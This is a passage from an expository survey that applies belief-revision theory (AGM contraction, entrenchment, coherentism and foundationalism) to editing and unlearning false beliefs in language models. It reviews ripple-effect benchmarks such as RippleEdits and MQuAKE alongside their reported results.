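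The results depend on which beliefs the model holds independently. If it had only ever inferred b and d, its base would be {c, s, f, r} and the only kernel of c would be {c}. Removing c would then also remove b and d, leaving only s. Yet before the edit, this model and the original would have answered every question alike, so an editor cannot tell from a model's answers alone how much there is to remove. The encyclopedia calls such bases statically but not dynamically equivalent.

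The results also depend on treating the rules as fixed. In a real model the rules are learned too, and an editor could block c by removing the two rules that lead to it. The model would still believe in the bridges, the shrinking Earth and the faulty instruments, but would no longer conclude from them that the continents have never moved.

### Entrenchment

Gärdenfors and Makinson's way of choosing between cuts is to rank beliefs by entrenchment, so that the least entrenched go first. Write p ≤ q if q is at least as entrenched as p. The ranking has to satisfy five postulates:

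- Transitivity: if p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r, for any three sentences.
- Dominance: if p implies q, then p ≤ q. Giving up q would force p out as well, so giving up p is the smaller loss.
- Conjunctiveness: p ≤ (p and q), or q ≤ (p and q). To give up the conjunction, a reasoner has to give up one of its parts.
- Minimality: sentences the reasoner does not believe rank lowest (as long as K is consistent).
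- Maximality: only logical truths rank highest.

Dominance and Conjunctiveness make a conjunction exactly as entrenched as its weaker part, so a belief is at least as entrenched as the weakest member of any set that implies it. Suppose that in the geology model both observations, f and r, are more entrenched than c. Since c and f imply b, and c and r imply d, both b and d must be at least as entrenched as c. But b and d together imply c, so c must be at least as entrenched as the weaker of them. This means c is exactly as entrenched as the weaker of b and d, so an editor can't start with b or d expecting it to be easier to dislodge than c.

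A ranking of beliefs by entrenchment then determines which survive. In the standard test, a belief q survives the loss of p if "p or q" is more entrenched than p. Gärdenfors finds this comparison somewhat counterintuitive and also describes a simpler version by Hans Rott, in which q survives if q itself is more entrenched than p. Under Rott's test, if b ranks level with c while s and d rank higher, a model that gives up c also gives up b. If b ranks higher than c, then s and d cannot, and the model gives up s and d along with c. These are the two cuts in the table. When the model gives up b, what else it loses depends on whether it holds c more firmly than b. If it does, f can rank no higher than b, and the model also gives up f, the belief about fossils.

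So which beliefs must go depends on where the ranking comes from. According to the encyclopedia, the basic idea was that beliefs with more explanatory power should outlast those with less, and that a natural law should generally outlast a single fact. That is reasonable advice for someone whose theories are mostly right. In the geology model, however, c explains a great deal and f is one observation about bones, so the advice favours the false theory over the evidence against it. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) points out that AGM requires a ranking of this sort but offers limited guidance on how to get one from users, data or experts. For language models, experiments are needed to find out how firmly different beliefs are held.

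A belief may also be so entrenched that nothing removes it. Some logicians reject the success postulate because it does not allow for this. In Makinson's screened revision, for example, a reasoner has a set of core beliefs and rejects any new information that contradicts them. If c were a core belief, the correction would not change the geology model.

### Giving up several beliefs at once

The trouble with the cuts in the table is that each has a single target. Logicians have also studied multiple contraction, in which a reasoner gives up several beliefs together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes choice contraction, which has to remove at least one belief on a list, from package contraction, which has to remove all of them. If B is the list and A the base, and B contains no logical truths, package contraction must leave nothing in B that still follows:

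B ∩ Cn(A ÷ B) = ∅

This is much closer to what removing a false belief system requires. With B = {b, c, s, d}, each of the four is a kernel of itself, so all four have to go. Every other kernel in the table contains at least one of them, so removing the four breaks those kernels too. The model keeps f and r and loses no true beliefs.

Removing the same four beliefs one at a time can be much worse. Suppose the editor starts with d and makes the smallest cut, which removes d and r. The editor then targets b and removes b and f. Only c and s remain, and removing them leaves the model with no beliefs. Each step removed no more than it had to, but both true beliefs were lost because the other false beliefs were still in place at each step and had to be stopped from implying the target. A batch method such as MEMIT can at least specify all its targets at once, although it cannot break their other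 supports.

Package contraction needs a complete list of the false beliefs. In this example, the editor can do without one by targeting c and making both of its cuts together, which removes every belief that appears in any kernel of c. That removes b, c, s and d and again leaves f and r, because neither observation supports c. The same policy applied to b would remove b, c and f, and leave s and d. The editor therefore needs to find the central belief and know its kernels. Deep unlearning, the nearest counterpart of kernel contraction in work on language models, also requires knowing what implies what.

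### The dispute over Recovery

Recovery is the most disputed postulate. If a reasoner gives up p and then accepts it again, Recovery requires the reasoner to regain every belief given up along with p.

This holds for belief sets because they contain all their own logical consequences. Suppose K contains p and q. It then also contains "if p, then q", which follows from q. A contraction by p that loses as little as possible would drop this conditional only if adding it to the remaining beliefs would bring back p. The remaining beliefs would then imply "if (if p, then q), then p". That sentence is logically equivalent to p, so they would already imply p, and the contraction would have failed. The conditional therefore survives in every remainder, so adding p back also restores q.

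Recovery raises a worrying possibility of relapse. A geology model that satisfied it could give up c and s but keep the belief that if the continents have never moved, the Earth shrank as it cooled. Anything that later restored c would then restore the whole theory.

A belief base contains such a conditional only if the reasoner holds it independently, so Recovery can fail. Suppose the model gives up c by removing c, s and d, and later relearns c. It gets d back through r, but it does not get s back. How much returns depends on what the editor left in place. If the editor removed only c and b, relearning c restores b through f, and relearning b restores c through s, so relearning either one restores the entire system. If the editor removed all four false beliefs, relearning c would still restore b and d, but relearning any one of the others would restore nothing else. Relearning experiments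 on language models similarly test whether removed knowledge returns.

The usual argument for Recovery is a simple case in which someone stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket, then believes it again, and seems to be back where she started. The encyclopedia gives two counterexamples. In the first, a person has read that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book was a novel and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source later tells him that she did have a child. Under Recovery, he would again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, though his only evidence for this was the novel. In the second, someone gives up the belief that George is a criminal, and with it the belief that George is a mass murderer. Under Recovery, this person would have to conclude that George is a mass murderer on learning that he is a shoplifter.

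These examples seem convincing, and the Cleopatra case resembles a model that learned its geology from a discredited source. But Recovery has proved difficult to replace. One condition looks weaker, since it requires only that every dropped belief contributed in some way to implying p, but for belief sets it entails Recovery. Rott's simpler test avoids Recovery, but it implies that for any two beliefs that are not logical truths, there is at least one whose removal means losing the other too, even if one is about a parked car and the other about who wrote *The Tempest*. According to the encyclopedia, the search for a plausible contraction of belief sets without Recovery is still open. On bases, a condition called Relevance serves the same purpose of preventing needless losses.

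The dispute matters more for unlearning than for model editing. Gärdenfors reports that the Levi identity produces a proper revision whether or not its contraction step satisfies Recovery, and that Rott's test and the standard one lead to the same revisions. Once the reasoner accepts ¬p, the leftover conditionals that begin "if p" add nothing, because they all follow from ¬p.

### How loosely the theory fits a language model

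No person or language model believes everything that follows from their beliefs. Levi therefore interpreted a belief set as what someone is committed to believing, which is usually more than they actually believe. Under this interpretation, AGM describes what a model could infer from the beliefs that remain after an edit. Whether the model makes those inferences depends on how well it reasons and whether anyone asks, so the theory fits better as models become more capable.

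A model's beliefs can also be inconsistent without including every proposition. Belief bases allow for this, since there are many inconsistent bases. A reasoner with a base can reverse the order in the Levi identity, adding p first and then removing the grounds for ¬p. In the same way, an editor who had already inserted a new fact could in principle go on to remove the grounds for its negation.

In AGM, a reasoner either accepts a sentence or does not, with no degrees of belief. Entrenchment is not a degree of confidence, because someone can be equally sure of two beliefs but more willing to give up one of them. Language models show a similar difference. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes how strongly a model supports a claim on its own from how well that support holds up across the model's other commitments. The study tested 12 models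 with 3 to 72 billion weights on claims about city locations, medicine uses and word meanings. Among claims to which a model assigned equal probability, the less stable ones moved more, on average, under repeated challenge in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject. A model's stated confidence in c is therefore an incomplete guide to how entrenched c is.

A more basic difference is that a model's weights contain no sentences to remove. In the theory, {b} is one kernel of b, and removing b breaks it. Hochman and colleagues' results suggest that in a model, an editor may have to break even that kernel in several sets of layers. Almeida and Casals also note that AGM revision is co-NP-complete in the worst case, which puts exact revision out of reach for collections of beliefs as large as a language model's. The theory is therefore more useful for checking an edit than for working out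 which edit to make.

### Do models revise as the theory requires?

An edit would need to do less if the model could work out the rest of the revision itself. *AGM-Bench* (2026) tests whether models revise rationally when they receive new information that may contradict what they were told before. Its 2,400 synthetic reasoning scenarios have controlled logical complexity and cover six postulates for a single revision: Success, Consistency, Inclusion, Vacuity, Extensionality and Preservation. In AGM, Preservation is the part of Vacuity that forbids dropping old beliefs when the new information contradicts none of them. The benchmark uses the term more broadly, for the stability of unrelated beliefs in general.

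It also tests repeated revision, for which AGM provides few rules, using four further postulates by Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl, as set out by Freund and Lehmann. Under two of them, if a later piece of information implies or contradicts an earlier one, the result should be the same as if only the later one had arrived. The other two prevent learning a claim from counting against it. If some later information would have led the reasoner to accept the claim, or at least not to reject it, that should still be true if the reasoner learned the claim first. Freund and Lehmann proved that the postulate about contradictory information is inconsistent with AGM when read as a rule about belief sets, so violating it is less clearly irrational than failing to accept a correction.

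All seven models in the study satisfied Success and Consistency at high rates, meaning they accepted the new information and avoided contradicting themselves. But they systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation, so they changed more than the new information required. Over repeated revisions, they erred both by keeping retracted information and by dropping beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. Reasoning models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 handled a single revision better than ordinary chat models, but got worse faster as revisions accumulated. Those two models date from early 2025, and current ones may well do better.

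The scenarios give the model the old beliefs and the correction as text. This is easier than the situation after a weight edit, when the model has no new information to reason from and is not told that one of its beliefs has changed. A premise in a prompt may also lack the support that a belief from pretraining has. A model that passed every test in the benchmark could still fail to notice, after an edit to b, that c and f imply b.

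## Why a coherent set of false beliefs resists correction one at a time

AGM shows which beliefs an editor has to remove together, but does little to explain why a false belief system should resist correction. Philosophers who study how beliefs justify one another argue that if a belief fits well with many others, keeping it seems reasonable to whoever holds it, and the evidence against it seems mistaken.

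### The web of belief

Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, argued that beliefs about the world are tested against experience together, not one by one. He pictured them as a fabric that touches experience only at its edges. When an observation conflicts with these beliefs, some belief has to change, but the observation doesn't determine which one. "Any statement can be held true come what may", he wrote, if its holder makes drastic enough changes elsewhere, for example by pleading hallucination. The geology model similarly uses d to dismiss the instrument readings and keep c.

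Quine also described a natural tendency to disturb the whole system of beliefs as little as possible. A surprising observation might change someone's belief about whether there are brick houses on Elm Street, but not her beliefs about physics. This tendency works well if the central beliefs are sound, but in the geology model it protects c from revision.

Coherentism holds that beliefs justify one another by fitting together. Van Cleve's *Why Coherence Is not Enough* defines the opposing view, foundationalism, as the view that people are justified in holding some basic beliefs without any reason for them, and that all other justified beliefs depend at least partly on these. The classical argument for foundationalism is that otherwise every reason would need a further reason. The philosopher Laurence BonJour answered in 1985 that justification isn't linear. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia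 of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, he held that coherence justifies a whole system of beliefs, and that a single belief is justified by belonging to that system.

BonJour's first criteria for coherence are logical and probabilistic consistency. Coherence also increases with the number and strength of the inferences that connect the beliefs, and decreases if the system splits into unconnected parts or contains unexplained anomalies. The old geology does well by these criteria. Its four false beliefs are consistent with each other and with both observations, the rules connect them closely, and d explains away the instrument readings. Deleting b would make the system less coherent because it would leave the matching fossils unexplained.

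### What happens when a belief loses its grounds

The two theories disagree about what should happen to a belief when the original reason for it is gone. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) treats AGM as an example of the coherence approach and a reason maintenance system, a program Doyle published in 1979, as an example of the foundations approach. The program records the reasons for each belief. Each reason lists which beliefs must be present, which must be absent, and what follows. The program holds a belief only as long as at least one non-circular chain of reasons leads to it.

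Suppose the geology model learned c directly from its training text, then inferred b from c and the fossils, and d from c and the instrument readings. If someone then withdraws the independent reason for c, the three beliefs still support one another, since b and d together imply c. A reasoner that checked only whether its beliefs fit together would keep all three. Doyle's program would drop them, because every remaining argument for c depends on c itself.

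In *The dynamics of belief systems*, Gärdenfors (1992) accepted that people sometimes must give up beliefs because the reasons for them prove invalid, as when a measuring instrument malfunctions. But in a passage that Doyle quotes, he called it "intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs", and he thought it rarely worthwhile because people seldom have to withdraw a justification. He hoped that a ranking of beliefs by entrenchment could replace recorded reasons. Suppose someone believes that it is raining and that Oscar is wearing his hat. If she gives up the belief about rain, the ranking determines whether she also gives up the belief about the hat, and so shows whether the rain was her reason for it.

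Doyle replied that there was not yet a satisfactory way to derive reasons from a ranking. The best candidate counts one belief as a reason for another only if giving up the first would remove the second, so it misses reasons that have a backup. In the geology example, s would not count as a reason for c, because b and d would still imply c without it. He also argued that a ranking that contained all the reasons would probably take at least as much work to keep up to date as the reasons themselves.

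He also showed that the approaches are more similar than they seem. Suppose his program has a default reason for every belief, which is to hold it unless someone has directly challenged it. The program then keeps beliefs even after their original grounds are gone, much as a coherentist would. So an editor needs to know whether a model's beliefs depend on particular grounds or persist by default.

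### Beliefs that outlast their grounds

People often seem to keep their beliefs by default. Gilbert Harman emphasised this in *Change in View* (1986). As Feldman (1989) summarises it in a review, people generally can't remember their original justifications and shouldn't try, because the effort would clutter their minds. If they had to give up every belief whose justification they had forgotten, they would lose most of their beliefs. Harman concluded that people should give up a belief only when they come to believe that their reasons for it were no good.

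Feldman thought this too permissive. He had forgotten how he first learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right, which gave him a new justification for believing it. But if he believed that next Sunday would be sunny without a forecast or any such general support, he thought the belief would be unjustified, even if he had no particular reason to distrust it.

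People can keep a belief even after learning that the evidence for it was worthless. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, told participants that they had succeeded or failed at an unfamiliar task, then explained thoroughly that the feedback had been fixed in advance and assigned at random. The false impressions could persist after this explanation in two experiments, with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates. To study the role of explanation, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, gave people two invented case studies suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones. They asked some participants to write down why this might be so before revealing that the cases were fictitious. Such an explanation could plausibly sustain the belief, because it doesn't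 mention the case studies and still seems sensible without them.

A pretrained language model resembles Harman's forgetful reasoner in that it has no record of which documents taught it what. Convincing it that the old geology textbooks were unreliable might therefore leave its belief in land bridges unchanged.

In *Measuring Change and Coherence in Evaluating Potential Change in View*, Harman, Bienkowski and colleagues (1987) state another of Harman's principles, a rule against giving up anything one can "infer right back". The geology model can infer b right back from c and the fossils, so by Harman's standards it would be unreasonable for the model to give up b alone. Harman and his colleagues also say that a reasoner must weigh the amount of change against the gain in explanatory coherence. Replacing a false belief system takes a large change but may gain a lot of coherence, while a small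 correction may gain none. They tried the simplest way of comparing the two, requiring at least one new explanation for each new belief, but it failed on ordinary cases. If Albert says that Jack is a philosopher, a listener may infer that Albert believes it and that he wants the listener to know it. These two new beliefs provide only one explanation.

### Coherence as a score

Thagard's *Explanatory coherence* proposes principles for deciding which beliefs fit together. A hypothesis coheres with whatever it explains, and hypotheses that jointly explain something cohere with one another. Two claims conflict if they contradict each other or if they are separate, competing explanations of the same thing. Observations have some credibility of their own but can still be rejected.

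*Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997) turns the general idea into a calculation. Each pair of beliefs that cohere has a positive constraint, which the reasoner satisfies by accepting both or rejecting both. Each pair that conflict has a negative constraint, which the reasoner satisfies by accepting one and rejecting the other. Every constraint has a weight, and the most coherent set of beliefs is the one with the highest total weight of satisfied constraints, W (not the weight matrix from the editing formulas).

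In an invented example, four false beliefs support one another, with a positive constraint of weight 1 linking each of the six pairs. One piece of evidence, which the reasoner always accepts, conflicts with each of the four beliefs, also with weight 1.

| False beliefs rejected | From mutual support | From the evidence | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
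| 4 | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Rejecting all four beliefs is by far the most coherent option. But whichever belief the reasoner gives up first, W falls from 6 to 4, because the rejected belief no longer matches the three that remain. W rises above 6 only when the reasoner rejects the fourth.

One method Thagard and Verbeurgt describe for raising W is to keep changing whichever single belief would raise it most, until no change would help. A reasoner that worked this way would change nothing if it started with all four false beliefs accepted. If an editor had already removed one, the reasoner would restore it, because that would raise W from 4 to 6. If the editor had removed two, restoring one would leave W at 4 while rejecting a third would raise it to 6, so the reasoner would reject the third and then the fourth without further editing.

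Rejecting the first belief would raise W if the evidence against each belief weighed more than 3. A larger system would need stronger evidence. With ten false beliefs that all support one another, rejecting one breaks nine links, so the evidence against it would have to weigh more than 9.

Hansson suggests in *Coherentist Contraction* that, at a minimum, a coherent set of beliefs should stay coherent after one is given up. For example, he believes that he posted a letter to a colleague in Buenos Aires and that the colleague has read it. If he stopped believing that he had posted it, it would be odd to keep believing that the colleague had read it. Correcting a single belief in a false belief system tends to leave other beliefs without support in the same way.

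The calculation is greatly simplified because it handles only pairs of beliefs, whereas in the geology example b implies c only together with another belief, either s or d. Thagard and Verbeurgt also proved that finding the best score is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large set of beliefs. Their approximate methods did well on the cases they tried, including some from the history of science, but a reasoner that uses an approximation can get stuck, as the search above does. A language model may not work towards coherence at all. If training never taught it to revise its beliefs, as Hase and colleagues suspect, it would have no tendency to restore a deleted belief, but also none to finish a correction that an editor had begun.

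### Coherence without truth

A set of beliefs can be perfectly coherent and wholly false. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, points out that a well-composed novel may be far more coherent than reality. The alternative-systems objection to coherentism is that for any coherent system, there could be equally coherent systems that contradict it. If coherence were enough for justification, people would be justified in believing whichever coherent system they held.

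The objection can be stated exactly in the constraint model. If the reasoner accepted everything it now rejects and rejected everything it now accepts, every satisfied constraint would stay satisfied, so W would be the same. If the illustration included no evidence, accepting all four false beliefs and rejecting all four would both score 6, so coherence alone would give no reason to prefer either.

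BonJour replied by giving observation a special role. He called some beliefs "cognitively spontaneous", meaning that they simply occur to people, as when someone looks up and finds herself believing that it is raining. Such beliefs keep occurring whether or not they fit the system, so a fiction would have trouble staying coherent with all of them. Thagard's principle about observations gives them a similar role, and Thagard and Verbeurgt accept that without this principle there would be little reason to think that coherent beliefs match the world.

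This reply is less reassuring for a language model. A model that learns only from text has only reports of observations, and old geology books present those reports together with the old theory. Even someone who observes something directly can explain it away, as the geology model does with d.

Coherence could still indicate truth if the beliefs came from separate sources. The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that when several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, the best explanation is that it's true. He thought each witness needed at least a little credibility to begin with. BonJour disagreed, and held that independence was enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proof by Olsson that Lewis was right, given the standard definitions. Let A be the story, and E₁ and E₂ the two witnesses' reports of it. Suppose that neither report alone changes the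 probability of A, and that once one knows whether A is true, neither report makes the other more or less likely. Then

P(A | E₁, E₂) = P(A)

so the agreement adds nothing. Michael Huemer, who had earlier published a similar argument, later rejected both assumptions. Ted Poston argues that the result depends on the probabilistic framework and doesn't apply to Thagard's theory.

Agreement among sources is stronger evidence when the sources are independent. Suppose a story has a 10% chance of being true, and each witness is twice as likely to tell it if it is true as if it is false. One report raises the chance to 18%, and five independent reports raise it to 78%. If four of the witnesses only repeat the first, the chance stays at 18%. Similarly, a model may be trained on hundreds of books that assume fixed continents, but many of those books may have copied the same few authorities. The same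 problem arises when an editor teaches a model the true theory with thousands of machine-written documents based on one description.

More coherence doesn't always mean a higher probability of truth, even with good sources. In one of Olsson's examples, two witnesses both say that Steve committed a robbery, while two others both say that it was Steve, Martin or David. One common measure of coherence divides the probability that both statements are true by the product of their separate probabilities. By this measure, agreement on Steve is more coherent because it is more specific. It is also less likely to be true, since Steve is only one of the three. Olsson considers this comparison unfair because it ignores the evidence provided by the witnesses' having made the statements.

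Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that no measure of coherence always gives the more probable set of claims the higher score, even if the sources are independent, somewhat credible and equally reliable. They found two sets of three claims where which set is more probable depends on how reliable the sources are, so any fixed ranking of the two is wrong at some level of reliability. Olsson proved a similar result in 2005 with two witnesses who say the same thing. Some philosophers object to what these proofs hold constant. Others accept the proofs but think coherence is still a useful, fallible sign of truth. Computer simulations by Staffan Angere support this view, since for almost all the established measures, the more coherent set was also the more probable one in most cases.

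### Two predictions

Foundations and coherence theories of belief predict different results from editing. If a model's beliefs depend on their grounds, as in Doyle's program, then removing the beliefs that support a false system should make the rest of it disappear too, without being edited or replaced. Kernel contraction is one way to choose which beliefs to remove.

If a model instead keeps the set of beliefs that fits together best, removing supports may not be enough to correct false beliefs, because they often explain something. In an extended version of the illustration, each of the four false beliefs explains one fact that the reasoner always accepts. A rival theory explains all four facts and conflicts with each false belief. Every new constraint has a weight of 1.

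| Final beliefs | W |
|---|---|
| The four false beliefs, without the rival | 14 |
| Neither the false beliefs nor the rival | 10 |
| The rival, without the false beliefs | 18 |

Removing the false beliefs without a replacement now leaves the reasoner less coherent than it was at the start, because nothing explains the four facts. Giving up the false beliefs increases coherence only if the reasoner accepts the rival. Coherentism therefore predicts that the old system will persist or return until the model has a better account of the same facts. The order of changes still matters, because even after the reasoner accepts the rival, the first correction lowers W. As the reasoner gives up the false beliefs one at a time, W goes from 14 to 12, 12, 14 and finally 18.

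An experiment could compare two copies of a model that believes the old geology. In the first, the editor would remove the beliefs that support c and leave the fossils unexplained. The second would learn plate tectonics, with nothing deliberately removed. If the first copy lost c and did not return to it when asked about the fossils, the result would support the foundations view. If the first copy did return to c, but the second replaced it with the new theory, the result would support coherentism. Both predictions could also fail. A model that never learned to revise its beliefs might keep c after losing every reason for it, and continue to use it alongside plate tectonics.

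## Whether an edit changes the beliefs that follow from it

Researchers test whether an edit changes related beliefs by editing a fact, then asking questions whose answers depend on it, along with some whose answers should stay the same. For example, if a model answers after an edit that South America and Africa were once a single landmass, but still answers that the Atlantic has not widened, the edit has changed one answer without changing the geological beliefs that follow from it.

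### RippleEdits

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark of about 5,000 edits with roughly 19 to 27 test questions per edit. The facts come from Wikidata, a public database. Some edits add true facts that were new at the time, and the others replace a true fact with a false one of the same type, such as a different wife for Bill Gates.

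They sort the questions under six criteria. One example edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

| Criterion | Question | Correct answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | Prince, because the relation holds both ways |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Carminowe's profession is now among them |
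| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe is now one, because Prince founded it |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Rogers Nelson? | Carminowe is now one, because this is another name for Prince |
| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, other than Carminowe? | Still Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

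Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had worked on the direct question, and only test questions for which the model already knew the underlying facts. These are the percentages correct for GPT-2 XL, averaged over the benchmark's three subsets:

| Method | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 39.1 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 34.4 |
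| ROME | 26.5 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 37.6 |
| MEMIT | 29.0 | 35.3 | 39.1 | 39.1 |

Only subject aliasing was reliably easy, with scores of at least 86.8% in every setting. Larger models did better. With ROME on GPT-J, logical generalization was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects but 5.5% for famous ones, perhaps because a model stores more facts about famous subjects, so more has to change. This is discouraging for editing a belief as central as c, the claim that the continents have never moved.

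In most failures, the model's answer changed, but not to the correct one. In a sample of 200 failures from LLaMA 7B edited with ROME, the model kept its old answer in 20.5% of cases, gave a non-answer such as "unknown" in 45%, and produced a wrong object or unrelated text in the rest.

The best method Cohen and colleagues tested put the new fact before the question, introduced by "Imagine that", and left the weights unchanged. It beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA, and GPT-3 averaged between 78% and 90% with it, depending on the subset. These models could evidently work out many consequences of a fact in the prompt, but did so much less often when an edit had put the fact in their weights. However, telling a model to imagine something means telling it to suppose the fact rather than believe it, and Sutradhar and Roger's results suggest that models often treat facts in a prompt as suppositions.

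### Chained questions

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests chains of two to four facts. In one case, the edits make James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and move his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. When asked which city is home to the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator, the model should now answer Beijing instead of Emeryville, where Pixar is.

The table gives percentages for GPT-J on the false edits. A chained question counts as correct if the model answers any of three phrasings.

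| Method | Recalls the edited fact | Recalls every fact in the chain | Answers the chained question | Answers it when prompted to reason in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 100 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

After editing with MEMIT, the model could state every fact in the chain in 91% of cases but combined them correctly in 7%. On a second set of edits, which reflected real changes such as a new prime minister, ROME and MEMIT both scored 100% on the edited facts and 0.3% on the chained questions, so the failure isn't explained by the edits being false.

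Part of the reason is which layer the edit changes. A question about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't mention Prince, so the model has to work out who the founder is before it can look up his siblings. By then the computation may have passed the layer that ROME edited. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) calls this "hopping too late" and counters it by writing the same fact into several layers. This nearly doubled accuracy on two-step questions, raising it by 15.5 points, but made the edits somewhat less specific and the generated text somewhat less natural.

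Questions that take more steps to answer are harder still. *Model Editing with Graph-Based External Memory* (2025) reports that its own method, tested on GPT-J, scored 46.7% on two-step questions, 39.7% on three-step questions and 23.1% on four-step questions.

Zhong and colleagues also proposed MeLLo, a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It splits a question into steps, has the model answer each one, and checks each answer against a stored list of edits. With GPT-3.5, it scored 91.1% on the real changes. On the false edits, it scored 52.1% when the list held one case's edits and 30.9% when it held those of 3,000 cases. Some scores from the 3,000-case setting are unreliable, because *DeepEdit* (2024) found that edits from different cases conflicted and made 998 of the 3,000 reference answers wrong. Zhong and colleagues corrected the set in September 2024. Like other methods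 that store edits separately, MeLLo leaves the old belief in place.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods do better, though some of the scores need careful reading. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied 839 edits about famous subjects from RippleEdits to Llama 3 8B. Their method, JNO, computes the new values for a fact and its consequences together, and limits changes that are likely to disturb facts it should preserve.

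| Method | Edited fact | Logical generalization | Subject aliasing | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.3% | 53.8% | 58.2% | 36.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2% | 60.5% | 62.6% | 55.7% |
| JNO | 96.2% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 72.4% |

In this comparison, every method received a list of related facts to change along with the main one. The scores therefore measure how well a method inserts consequences that someone has already worked out, and the methods still got more than a quarter of them wrong.

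RippleEdits also makes some edits appear to propagate better than they do. In *PropMEND*, Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) used a test set with 2,959 questions whose answers should reflect the edit. For 1,373 of them, the answer appeared word for word in the edited sentence. Training a small Llama model on that sentence raised its score on these questions from 11.6% to 76.0%, but lowered its score on the others from 9.2% to 7.8%. Their method trains a second network to adjust the weight change so that the edited model can answer questions about the edit's consequences. It scored 22.4% on the questions whose answers were not in the sentence, compared with 12.7% for MEMIT. On a separate dataset, it scored 64.0% for kinds of relations and entities it had trained on but 17.7% for new ones, so it had learned little about drawing consequences in general.

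The strongest recent results on MQuAKE come from Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*. Like CODE, their method embeds each new fact in a story and trains a copy of the model to answer without the story as the original does with it. The difference is in the questions, which use the new fact as a step towards something else. If Robert Sterling becomes head of McDonald's, for example, a training question asks for the slogan of the company he leads. These are results for Qwen3-32B on MQuAKE's false edits:

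| Method | Edited fact, answered at once | Edited fact, after reasoning | Chained question, answered at once | Chained question, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 97.6% | 35.5% | 17.6% | 14.2% |
| Story method, trained on answers | 98.6% | 72.3% | 89.0% | 43.6% |
| Story method, trained on reasoning too | – | 97.9% | – | 83.0% |

The drop from 97.6% to 35.5% matters most for entrenched beliefs. AlphaEdit changed the model's immediate answers, but when the model reasoned first, it usually failed to give the new answer. In one example of how this can happen, a model had been trained with stories, but only on answers, not reasoning. It recalled the edited claim that Harry Kendall Thaw was married to Vishal Bhardwaj, described it as fictional and returned to its earlier belief. Training on reasoning as well as answers largely prevented such reversals.

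Implausibility can't fully explain why models reject edits. MQuAKE's edits are often absurd (one makes Swedish the official language of Japan), so a model may have good reason to reject them. But Gao and colleagues also tested plausible changes involving invented people, such as new company heads, and AlphaEdit's score still fell from 96.5% to 17.5% when the model reasoned first.

The training covers some consequences of each new fact, which may account for part of the improvement but probably not all of it. On questions that combined two or three of the plausible new facts, the model scored 99.0% when it reasoned first, even though each training question combined only one new fact with older knowledge. When the same training used only direct questions, the model scored 84.4%.

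### What determines where an edit spreads

The update formula for ROME spreads a change to subjects with similar keys. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, found a related pattern using gradients. The gradient of a fact records how the probability of its answer would respond to a small change in each weight. For facts x and y, with questions q and answers a, they define

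GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(aᵧ | qᵧ))

The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. A small step along one fact's gradient changes the other's probability by roughly the step size times the dot product of the two gradients, so facts with similar gradients should move together. For one weight matrix and one word, the gradient is δkᵀ, where k is the key and δ is the direction in which the layer's output would have to move. The cosine for two facts is then cos(δ₁, δ₂) × cos(k₁, k₂). If the keys have a similarity of 0.6 and the output directions 0.5, GradSim is 0.3. Neither factor depends on whether one fact implies the other.

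Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B with ROME and MEMIT. GradSim had a correlation of up to 0.85 with success on the RippleEdits questions whose answers should reflect the edit. It also helped explain some errors. After an edit made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", and the gradients for the plain and negated statements were very similar. When asked what language he speaks, the models tended to answer "Syria", and the gradient for that answer was closer to the edit's gradient than the one for "Arabic" was. In a model that handles Chinese and English, edits rarely carried over from one language to the other, and GradSim was close to zero.

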